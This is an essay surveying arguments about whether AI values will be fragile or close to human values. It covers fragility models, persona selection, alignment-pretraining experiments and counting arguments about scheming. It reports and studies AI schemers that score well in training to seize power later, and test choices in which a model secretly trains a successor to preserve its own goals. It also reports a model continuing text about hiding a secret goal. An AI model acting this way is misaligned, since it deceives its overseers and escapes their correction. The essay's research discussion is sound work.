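Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the AI's preferences could be complex. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another part of the companion, Soares tells a parable about an AI that kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets look vaguely human, and no two of their utterances are alike, but nobody is watching and the AI has no feelings. The point that complexity is not enough to make an outcome valuable seems right, since Rule 30 also never settles into a visible pattern and its complexity benefits no one. However, the puppets are vaguely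 human because the AI picked up something from its training. How much it would pick up is the difficult question, and a parable can't settle it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Resources for Chapter 5* that a superintelligence would have little reason to keep people around for their usefulness, because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. If so, human welfare would depend on the AI caring about it directly, at least a little, which they think is unlikely.

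### Roads and schools

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add the missing explanation of why pursuing one thing should use up another. They attribute it to the shared limit that made their recommendation service reduce diversity and well-being. Their general model allows any number of attributes, each with a minimum value.

Suppose a town divides £10 million a year between roads, s₁, and schools, s₂, so that s₁ + s₂ = 10. Its true utility is ln s₁ + ln s₂. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so an extra million does more good when it goes to the one that has less. The town tells an optimiser to improve the roads and doesn't mention schools.

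| Roads, s₁ (the score) | Schools, s₂ | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the town starts with £2 million for roads, the optimiser helps the town until the split is even. After that, every improvement in the score makes the town worse off, and once roads get more than £8 million, the town is worse off than when it started. Raising road spending from £9.9 million to £9.99 million adds less than 1% to the score, but it takes nine-tenths of what the schools had left and lowers utility by 2.3 units. Each further tenfold cut to school funding lowers utility by about the same amount again, without limit.

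Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The simpler is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute the score ignores is at its minimum. If the schools still had a pound above their minimum, moving it to the roads would raise the score, so the optimiser would not have finished.

Their main theorem is about how bad things can get. Name any level of utility, however low. Whichever attributes the score covers, optimising it fully will bring people to that level or below, provided that the floor under a neglected attribute is low enough. The theorem also identifies exactly when this holds. For every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a compact set, which here means roughly that pushing any attribute far enough leads either to something impossible or to something bad. The logarithms meet this condition. (They aren't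 defined at zero or below, so in the town's case a "low enough" floor is a tiny positive sum rather than a large negative number.)

Both conditions matter. If utility were simply s₁ + s₂, every way of spending the £10 million would be worth 10, and the optimiser would do no harm. The compactness condition would fail because a gain in one attribute could make up for any loss in the other. If the law guaranteed schools £3 million, the optimiser would have to stop at 7 and 3, where utility is 3.04, which is lower than at the best split but higher than the 2.77 the town began with.

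The model also assumes that the attributes only ever compete. A town with terrible schools may eventually run short of engineers to build its roads, in which case an optimiser with enough foresight would pay for some teaching. Whether meeting people's needs would mainly help an AI pursue its objective or mainly take resources away from it is an empirical question. Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about efficiency implies that it would mainly take resources away, at least for a superintelligence that can do its own engineering.

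Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the optimiser to change anything its score leaves out. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, but when the budget is fully spent, as in the town, an optimiser that can't take money from the schools can't build more roads. It would also need a list of everything its score leaves out, which is hard to provide when there are many such things and nobody has written them down. The other remedy is to keep changing the score so that it always covers whatever would currently benefit most from more resources. The town would score roads until the budget was evenly split and then switch the optimiser off. This works only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from changing the score.

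### A small error in what?

In the town, the objective lacked half of what people wanted, which is a large error. *On the fragility of values*, a forum post, argues that some errors are far less dangerous than others. It imagines a true utility, U, with a hundred components such as friendship, love and autonomy, and sets U equal to its lowest component so that none can be neglected. If the programmers forget autonomy, an AI that maximises the other ninety-nine has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so U is probably zero too.

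Now suppose that the programmers include all hundred components but also add an irrelevant term, W, which is always between 0 and 1. An AI that maximises U + W might give up some U to increase W, but never more than one unit, because W can't rise by more than that. If the best possible world scores 1,000 on U, people lose at most a thousandth of that value. The loss is also small in the town if the optimiser maximises the true utility plus a bonus for roads of s₁/10, which also lies between 0 and 1. It spends about £6.2 million on roads and £3.8 million on schools, and utility is 3.16 instead of 3.22.

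This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an AI has to want exactly what people want and nothing else. It does little to solve the hard part, as the post concedes, because the AI must already have the complete U. The toy model's assumptions also make U fragile. If U were the average of the hundred components instead of the lowest, and they didn't compete, forgetting autonomy would reduce U by one per cent. One reader objected that taking the lowest could be worse than the problem it solves, since it might rule out enormous improvements to nearly everything because of a tiny loss in one component.

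A small error in describing human values can have a large effect. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives the example of a minus sign in front of an otherwise perfect description, which would make an optimiser seek the worst possible world. Other small errors have little effect, such as setting a thermostat to 20.5 degrees when 20 would be ideal. The note concludes with a guess that a fair share of the approximate values an AI might really end up with would lead to catastrophe, and a fair share would lead to something good.

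If an AI's score is within e of the true utility for every outcome the AI could bring about, then maximising the score loses at most 2e of utility. In the worst case, the score is e too high for the chosen outcome and e too low for the best one. So a disaster requires a score that is badly wrong for some outcome the AI could bring about. A score can closely match people's judgement in every case anyone has checked and still be badly wrong elsewhere, and a stronger search reaches more of the unchecked cases.

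Yudkowsky's 2009 essay claims that a future which nothing steers towards human values would contain almost nothing of worth. People often discuss it as if it made the stronger claim that every small error in a utility function is ruinous. Grace challenged that stronger claim, partly by pointing to how well AI systems have learned human faces. Yudkowsky's claim could be true even if nobody ever wrote down a utility function. People could also keep steering with the help of flawed AI systems, as long as they could correct mistakes faster than the mistakes spread. His conclusion also assumes that a decent world uses resources that most other goals would use differently. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model represents this competition for resources as a shared limit.

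### Would it apply to people too?

Carlsmith reconstructs the best general argument he has found for the stronger claim. Two slightly different sets of values agree fairly well about familiar options, but an extreme optimiser searches a far larger set of options, where the agreement may break down. If it breaks down completely, the fact that an option is best by the wrong values is no evidence of how good it is by the right ones, so you should expect it to be about as good as an option picked at random. A random arrangement of matter is worth nothing to most people. Carlsmith says the argument isn't conclusive, since someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

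The argument differs from the one about roads and schools. If the town chose its split at random, with every split equally likely, its average utility would be about 2.61. The road optimiser does worse than that once it spends much more than £8 million, because it takes the money from the schools. Competition for the same resources can therefore make the result worse than chance, whereas if the two scores merely stopped being related, we would expect a result typical of chance, like the coin tosses in the bus timetable.

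Carlsmith's main worry is that the general argument also applies to humans. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, with suffering counted against it, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree on most everyday questions and often belong to the same social circles. But given unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith adds that some of his friends see nothing wrong with endlessly repeating the best experience, or with living in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, those friends would destroy all value, much like the AI in the stock example that turns everything into paperclips.

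Robin Hanson, an economist and long-standing critic of Yudkowsky, makes a similar point. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he paraphrases the book's argument as the claim that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other conditions. Our descendants will live in other conditions too. According to Carlsmith, Hanson responds to talk of alien AI values by asking whether future humans won't be just as different by default.

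One answer is that people would come to agree if they thought long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Yudkowsky's own reasoning makes it harder to accept, since he holds that false beliefs lead to failure but unusual goals don't, so reflection can lead people to many different goals. Another answer is that human desires are mostly limited, since people want a good life for themselves and their families and don't need a galaxy for it. But an AI's desires might be limited too. Carlsmith thinks a great many people, if put in charge, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If he is right, the general argument fails for humans for some reason, and anyone who applies it to AI should be able to explain that reason and why it wouldn't also hold for a system trained on human writing.

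### What each version has to assume

| Claim | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| A future that nothing with human values steers is nearly worthless | Good futures are rare and don't arise as by-products; intelligence doesn't supply human values | Ruinous small errors |
| Extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values loses nearly everything | The two sets of values disagree badly somewhere within reach; what the optimiser finds there is worth little | A shared budget |
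| Optimising an incomplete score eventually does harm | Attributes compete; gains in one stop making up for losses in another; floors are low; nobody corrects the score | Superintelligence; the orthogonality thesis |
| Superintelligence built with current methods kills everyone | Training produces preferences that come apart from ours; the AI has the power to act on them | A mismatch that is only slight |
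| People's ideal futures are worthless to one another | The claim about slightly wrong values; differences that survive reflection | Anything about AI |

The more an AI's values differ from human values, the less optimisation it takes to produce a disaster. An AI that wanted only paperclips would be bad for people even if it pursued them half-heartedly, since hardly anything people want involves making paperclips. An AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty would probably behave much like an honest person in ordinary situations, and would have to take that idea very far before the difference became disastrous. The paperclip example is therefore misleading when used to support the claim that slight errors in an AI's values lead to disaster.

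Whether an outcome is worth little also depends on who is judging. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering would consider a universe of paperclips quite a good result, because paperclips don't suffer.

These claims about value don't settle whether an AI would try to take control. If taking over were easy and safe, an AI might do it even to improve a world it already considered 99% ideal. If it were difficult and risky, much would depend on how bad the AI considered a future run by people. Fragility affects this judgement too. An AI whose values were fragile in relation to ours would see almost no value in the future people would build, so it would have more reason to take the risk.

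## The view that systems trained on human data come close to human values by default

Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value all involve a goal with a part missing. Optimists argue that a network trained on human writing, pictures and judgements would pick up the parts that nobody remembers to list. The network would have to both learn human concepts and act on them, and there is much better evidence that networks do the first than the second.

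### Faces and nostrils

In *but exactly how complex and fragile*, Grace compares human values to human faces, which are also complicated. Someone describing a face from scratch would probably leave something out, such as the nostrils. A network that learns from photographs is unlikely to omit them, because nearly every photograph of a face shows nostrils. Its faces are imperfect, but most of them look like faces. Grace thinks that forgetting to say consciousness is good is a similar omission, so a system that learned about human flourishing from many examples would probably come much closer to human values than a written definition would. She even suspects that a hundred people working for a hundred years could write a definition that comes fairly close.

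She doesn't expect either method to get human values exactly right, so the argument is about how much harm the remaining error does. One reader replied that a maximiser would look for "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them. An image generator prompted for a face produces a fairly typical one, but a search for the image that a face detector rates highest may end with a pattern that nobody would recognise as a face.

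*Ironing Out the Squiggles* illustrates the problem with a network that sorts points by whether they lie at a distance of exactly 1 or exactly 1.3 from the centre of a high-dimensional space. A person would soon notice the rule. Training can easily make the network nearly always right, but getting the boundary exactly right is much harder. Image classifiers have the same weakness, and a search using the kind of procedure that trained them can find pictures they get wrong. So the comparison with faces supports the view well for systems that produce typical examples of what people like, but less well for systems that search hard for whatever their learned model rates highest.

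Grace also questions whether errors in the AI's values would be permanent. She agrees that imperfect values would be a big problem if the AI took over suddenly and kept its values forever. But it might instead become a large part of the world's systems while people could still modify it. The outcome would then depend on whether people correct it faster than its influence grows, though she doesn't measure either speed. She notes that companies and political processes already pursue goals that don't match broad human values, and that laws and social pressure more or less restrain them. She finds this somewhat alarming, but it isn't obvious to her that imperfect AI would be worse.

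### Trees and temperature

The comparison with faces assumes that a network generalises from its examples roughly as a person would. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. It holds that there are a limited number of good ways to summarise the world, so different learners settle on much the same concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applied the idea to human values in *Alignment By Default*.

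Wentworth's main example is the concept of a tree. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the facts about the trees, but nothing in it marks which molecules make up a tree. Many networks trained only to predict do have something that identifies trees, such as a single artificial neuron that activates when a tree is present. Wentworth's explanation is that most details of a tree, such as the position of one molecule in the bark, have no noticeable effect on anything across the field, whereas the presence of the tree does. A system with limited capacity therefore does well to keep a summary of what matters at a distance and drop the rest. People have limited capacity too, so they end up with a similar concept.

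Wentworth expects a good summary of human beings to include their values, just as a good summary of trees includes how they branch. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. This is more plausible for the things people care about, such as friends, food and pain, than for how people weigh them against each other. But a system that predicts human writing also needs some model of how people weigh them, for example to predict whether a character will give up her job to look after her father.

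Developers then try to get the system to use this representation by training it on feedback about what people want. The feedback is only a proxy, since people sometimes approve of things that merely look good. Wentworth hopes that the system can score well more easily by using its existing representation of human values than by learning the errors in the feedback. The feedback would have to be accurate enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn the quirks of the people providing it. He admits that no level of noise may meet both conditions.

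*Alignment By Default* gives this step a 10–20% chance. Multiplied by the 70%, that makes 7–14%, and the overall estimate is about a 10% chance of success in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. The main worry is that developers keep the systems that seem to behave well, and so may end up selecting for the appearance of good behaviour. The post still rates the approach as more promising than many elaborate proposals, partly because a system that really pursued human values could design its successor without adding to the errors at each generation.

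In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a limited version of the idea that different minds share concepts. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them by different hidden quantities. They ask when Alice can be certain that her quantity can be worked out from Bob's, whatever his is.

Suppose the two parts are well-separated chunks of gas in a sealed box, and Alice explains them by their temperature. Temperature meets two conditions:

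- **Mediation:** once Alice knows the temperature, the details of one chunk tell her nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** she can work out the temperature from either chunk alone.

Bob's quantity must also meet the mediation condition, so it must account for everything the two chunks have in common. That includes the temperature, since either chunk reveals it. Bob's quantity must therefore contain the temperature, even if he has never thought of it in those terms.

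Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice's guarantee requires both conditions. Bob's hidden quantity could be a complete description of either the left-hand chunk or the right-hand one. To be sure of translating from either, Alice needs a quantity that can be worked out from each chunk alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always give the same answer. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's answer, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

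Whether this applies to human values is an open question. The agents must agree in their predictions and in how they divide up the world, and some pairs of observations have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's examples come from physics and probability. Kindness might well fail the redundancy condition if the two parts were single afternoons in someone's life, because one afternoon often doesn't reveal whether a person is kind. Two separate years would work better, just as two batches of 500 rolls reveal a die's bias better than two single rolls. The theorem is also about whether Alice's concept can be recovered from Bob's, so Bob could understand kindness perfectly and still be unkind.

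### Do networks agree with one another?

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. If two networks both give robins and sparrows similar lists and lorries a very different one, their representations agree to that extent. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations agree more as the networks become more capable, even if one learned from pictures and the other from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as "already overwhelming" in its introduction and asks what drives it.

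Part of the apparent agreement comes from how researchers measure it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that making networks deeper or wider can alone raise the similarity scores. They corrected for this by calculating how high the scores get when the items are shuffled, as if each picture were paired with another picture's caption. After the correction, the convergence in overall layout largely disappeared. The same items were still close neighbours across networks, but the distances between them did not match.

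The correction is disputed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that kept their upward trend differ from the others in what they compare, as well as in whether they look at neighbours or at the whole layout. Researchers often report the best match among the networks' many layers, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting this maximum can remove the trend by itself. The overall layouts may therefore be converging after all.

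*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, is less encouraging. The models agreed most in the stages that take in the text, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. On a common similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Networks can evidently look alike because engineers gave them similar designs. Training may still contribute, since the study found almost no similarity at the first layer, where each model splits text up in its own way, and much more in the middle layers.

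*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar representations may reflect accidental correlations and don't show that networks have found a single underlying reality. Alignment by default doesn't need them to have found one. If networks pick up human concepts only because they learn from human data, that is enough for as long as developers use human data. The more serious problem is that similar representations of pictures and captions are weak evidence that networks represent values similarly. Two networks could represent robins and lorries in the same way while one groups white lies with kindness and the other groups them with fraud.

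### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for the AI company Anthropic, gives a more specific account of how human concepts could lead to human-like conduct in language models. It starts from pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. People wrote most of those documents and appear in many of them. To continue a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, the network needs some model of what each of them wants. The network therefore learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas. In post-training, developers reward the answers they like, and on this account the rewards mainly select and refine one character, the Assistant.

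Marks and colleagues give several reasons why training would reuse a character instead of building something new. The network can already simulate agents with all kinds of goals. Developers reward behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly show. And training probably adapts what is already there, as evolution did when it turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. Marks and colleagues are appealing to simplicity bias, the tendency of learning methods to find simple functions more often than complex ones.

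If this view is right, developers can leave most of the Assistant's character unspecified. According to *llms roleplay characters*, a commentary on the model, most AI companies ask for someone cheerful, helpful and truthful who won't embarrass the company, and leave the network to infer what kind of person acts like that. Similarly, ramps and rest breaks went together with punctuality in the old bus timetables. Bad traits also go together, as when training on insecure code makes a model hostile in unrelated conversations.

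Some of the evidence comes from what assistants write. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Anthropic's assistant Claude referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to being the Assistant. The same pattern exists before post-training, when it corresponds to helpful, professional human characters. Marks and colleagues caution that the parts of a network researchers can interpret may be disproportionately those that post-training reused, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

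### Fifteen million documents about AI

Networks also learn from a lot of text about AI, much of it about machines that turn on people. When researchers began an answer for Claude Opus 4 with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it is extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this, so it presumably came from stories about AI.

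In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly text about AI in the training data affects a model. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One version got ordinary web text, and another got web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other. Other language models generated these documents, nearly 15 million in all.

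They then gave each version 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, such as training a successor to follow its developers' goals or secretly training it to preserve the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
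|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on ordinary text scored only slightly below the 50% expected by chance, which may mean that it had no settled tendency either way. Still, anyone who expects human text to make models behave well by default would have hoped for a much lower figure. The fall to 9% came from documents that the researchers had planned, around 2,800 for each question. These documents specified behaviour by example instead of by rule.

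The 6% is better evidence for the optimists. Nobody had generated documents about those situations, so good conduct in some situations seems to have carried over to others. It didn't have to carry over far, because all the questions concerned AI safety and had the same format. A model that picks the right one of two answers may also act differently when it has a real task to finish.

Tice and colleagues next gave all four versions the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. Documents about badly behaved AIs made no difference in situations they didn't cover, and after post-training the version trained on them did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad tendencies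 easier for post-training to target, but they also report that other ways of adding such documents caused lasting harm.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

A capable AI will probably know a good deal about what people value, but it may not act on that knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that knows what people value but makes titanium cubes instead.

Marks and colleagues describe two opposite views of language models. In what they call the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulator, and only the characters it simulates have goals. If so, developers who gave the Assistant good intentions would have solved most of the alignment problem. In the other view, the network is like a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. It has alien goals and only plays the Assistant, so it could drop the act in unusual circumstances.

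The behaviour of networks outside conversations is evidence against an extreme version of the shoggoth picture. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting. The model continued the text as though the request were a line in a computer file, as a plain text predictor might. The researchers see few signs of coherent goals in such settings.

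A different experiment gives evidence against the idea of a neutral simulator. In it, a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle if a coin lands heads and a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The user's message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The network from which Anthropic made Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each result about half the time, across many versions of the test. Post-training had therefore influenced how the model continued the user's words, as well as what it wrote as the Assistant. The influence was benign here, but developers can't assume that post-training affects only the character they meant to shape.

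A possibility between these pictures matters more for proxy objectives. Suppose a company trains its assistant to keep users engaged, and the network learns to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would then pursue users' attention even though none of the characters has that goal. Every reply would sound like something a person might write, but the network would still select replies that raise the company's engagement score.

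Training can also produce goal-directed behaviour with no human character behind it. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without training on human games. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give such behaviour more opportunity to develop in language models. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but their impression from working with these systems every day is that the persona model did not become a worse guide to what assistants do. They are unsure how long this will last.

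### What behaviour can't reveal

Even a system that does its best to serve human values has to work out what they are. People make mistakes, so a system that learns from their behaviour has to separate what they want from how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two, even with a preference for simple explanations.

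Suppose Ana eats cake every evening, although there is fruit on the table.

| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Cake | She always picks the option that is best by her own standards |
| To avoid cake | She always picks the option that is worst by her own standards |
| Nothing in particular | She eats cake by reflex |

All three explanations predict the same behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, R is a reward function that scores actions by how much the person wants them, p is a planner that turns wants into behaviour, and π is the person's behaviour. An explanation fits if p(R) = π. They define −p as the planner that does with any set of wants what p would do with the opposite wants, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Every explanation of a person therefore has a counterpart in which the person wants the opposite, acts against those wants, and so behaves in exactly the same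 way. Watching Ana for longer wouldn't help, because the result holds even if the learner knows what she would do in every situation.

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A mirror image adds only a couple of minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. The crude explanations in the table are also about as simple as any explanation can be. Any explanation of Ana's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and "she wants to do exactly what she does" contains little more than that.

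A sensible explanation might be that Ana likes cake, wants to stay healthy and gives too much weight to the present, and it would have to include how strong each of these is. If a full description of her behaviour took 10,000 bits, the crude explanations might take 10,050 and the sensible one 12,000. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for a gap of this kind but don't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. The result about mirror images doesn't depend on the gap, but it assumes a reasonable choice of programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

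Solving this problem requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observation can't supply. Researchers often assume that people make random mistakes but tend to choose better options over worse ones. This rules out the perverse Ana, but it also makes the learner interpret systematic mistakes as preferences. If Ana eats cake every evening and regrets it every morning, the learner infers from her evening behaviour that she wants cake.

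Another approach is to examine how a person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and calculate from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her reasoning differs in the two cases, though she makes the same move. To tell from her reasoning what she wants, an observer would need to know which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

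People explain one another's wants and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. Their writing is full of these explanations, in novels, advice columns and messages that begin "I wish I hadn't". A network trained on it can learn what most people would say about Ana and the cake. In practice this largely answers Armstrong and Mindermann, but only if developers decide to trust the explanations people give. Those explanations differ between cultures, and people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

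The difficulty of distinguishing what people want from the mistakes they make matters more for some tasks than for others. A system that imitates people doesn't need to make this distinction, because it only has to predict what they would do. It does matter for a system that is supposed to pursue a person's aims better than she does. If Ana often buys cake, for example, the system has to judge whether she wants it or is making a mistake before it buys her more.

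## Whether counting possible programs predicts what training finds

Infinitely many programs give the right answer on every training example but differ on other inputs, and people would be happy with only a few of them. Some writers infer that training will probably produce one of the others. A May 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, gives a typical version of this argument: only a tiny fraction of all possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligent AI will probably have some other goal unless there is a good reason to think otherwise.

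### From many possibilities to a probable one

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the programs or goals that score well in training are not the intended one.
2. Training picks among them without favouring the intended one.
3. So training will probably produce an unintended one.

The first premise is hard to deny, but the argument depends mostly on the second. If the first were enough on its own, the same reasoning would prove that nobody will ever build a car, since almost no arrangement of car parts is a car.

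*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a version of the counting argument about schemers, which are AIs that understand they are in training and score well in order to gain power later for some goal of their own. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each training session. To score well without scheming, the model must want gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could instead want as many paperclips as possible over all time, or staples, or happiness, and it would still collect coins if it expected this to bring it power later. More goals are therefore compatible with scheming than with not scheming. This version takes into account that training selects strongly for high scores, because schemers get high scores too.

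Carlsmith doubts the strict counting argument, his name for inferring a probability directly from these numbers. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, it doesn't follow that Bob probably ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican. Training may likewise tend to produce one kind of model rather than another. Carlsmith finds what he calls the hazy counting argument more persuasive. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer, so without a good reason to think training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument is unprincipled.

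Carlsmith also shows that selection can quickly overcome a large numerical advantage. Suppose there are 2^100 (about 10^30) scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each training step at least halves the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps are then enough to overcome the difference, and training a very large model might take more than a million. But a step can only remove schemers if scheming affects what training selects for. Two models that give identical answers throughout training get identical scores, however many steps there are. Carlsmith hopes that scheming lowers a model's score, because a schemer has to use some of its computation to work out how to serve its hidden goal.

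### Four-digit sums

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning implies that training should nearly always produce a network that overfits, which everyone knows is false. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. There are more ways to overfit because a network has to compute something fairly specific to do well on new examples, whereas an overfitting network can do anything at all with them.

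Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every problem. The network trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all 992 right, so the examples barely reduced the exponent. Belrose and Pope report that standard software couldn't calculate what share of the remaining assignments get more than half of new problems right. Working with logarithms gives roughly one in 10^185,000,000. Yet networks trained on this task do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

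Networks can represent the bad assignments. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on their training examples but got less than 53% right on new ones, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%. Many of the poisoned networks had weights close to those that ordinary training found, so training passes near many bad solutions without settling on them.

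Belrose and Pope trace the error in counting possible programs to the principle of indifference, which tells us to give every outcome the same probability when we know of no reason to favour any. The principle works for the six faces of a die because people make dice to land on each face equally often. It fails for the angles at which a die could come to rest, since dice almost never balance on a corner. Belrose and Pope conclude that scheming has perhaps a 0.1% chance or less of arising spontaneously.

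The addition example refutes the version of the strict argument that counts possible behaviours and treats them all as equally likely. It is much weaker evidence for a figure as low as 0.1%. Researchers could detect overfitting by trying new examples and discard the methods that suffered from it, but a schemer, if one existed, would deliberately pass that kind of test.

### Twenty-seven fire alarms

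The main reply to Belrose and Pope is that they counted the wrong things. Training adjusts weights, and different weights often produce the same behaviour, so some behaviours are much easier for training to find than others.

A simple example is a fire alarm with a smoke sensor and a heat sensor, each of which reads 0 or 1. A tiny network multiplies each reading by its own weight, adds a third weight, and sounds the alarm if the total is above zero. Each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, so there are 27 possible settings. The training examples show three situations in which the alarm should stay silent: neither sensor is on, only the smoke sensor is on (someone is making toast), and only the heat sensor is on (the weather is hot). No training example has both sensors on.

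Two behaviours fit these examples. The alarm either never sounds or sounds only when both sensors are on. Counting behaviours gives even odds, but 12 of the 27 settings produce the first behaviour and only one produces the second. Someone who drew settings at random until one fitted the examples would get the silent alarm 12 times out of 13.

Simple behaviours can usually be produced by more settings because they leave more of the network free to vary. When the third weight is −1, for example, the alarm can sound only if the other two are both 1, so the other eight combinations all leave it silent. The effect grows quickly with size. If programs are 1,000 bits long, a general rule that takes 100 bits leaves 900 free, so 2^900 programs contain it. A table of the training examples that takes 600 bits leaves 400 free, so only 2^400 programs contain it, whatever they do with new cases. Programs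 with the rule outnumber programs with the table by 2^500 to one.

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and others argued that a proper count predicts generalisation and can still give worrying results when applied to goals. Carlsmith had noted that his "count" loosely stands in for a measure of how much of the space each possibility takes up.

The odds of an unintended result depend on both the number of unintended possibilities and how probable training makes each one:

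odds of an unintended result = (number of unintended possibilities × average probability of each) ÷ probability of the intended one

If there are a million unintended possibilities and each is a billionth as likely as the intended one, the odds are 1,000 to one in favour of the intended result. If each is a thousandth as likely, the odds are 1,000 to one against it. The number of possibilities is the same in both cases, so we learn very little from it alone. One critic in the discussion asked what counting still contributes when the probabilities largely determine the answer. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its chance of landing heads is close to 60%, even though almost every possible guess about that chance is wrong.

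The parody doesn't refute the argument once the count is corrected, but whether the second premise holds then depends on what training favours. The corrected count also doesn't guarantee that the favoured behaviour is good. In the fire alarm example, random draws strongly favour the simple behaviour, which is to let the building burn down.

### Drawing networks at random

Researchers can study the probability that a network assigns to different behaviours. Mingard and colleagues argue in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) that networks have a built-in simplicity bias that doesn't depend entirely on the training procedure.

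In *Loss landscapes are all you need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the training procedure matters. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The researchers instead used a "guess and check" method, in which they drew weights at random, discarded any network that didn't fit the training data, and tested the remaining networks on new examples. These networks also generalised, whereas they would have done no better than chance if every behaviour were equally likely.

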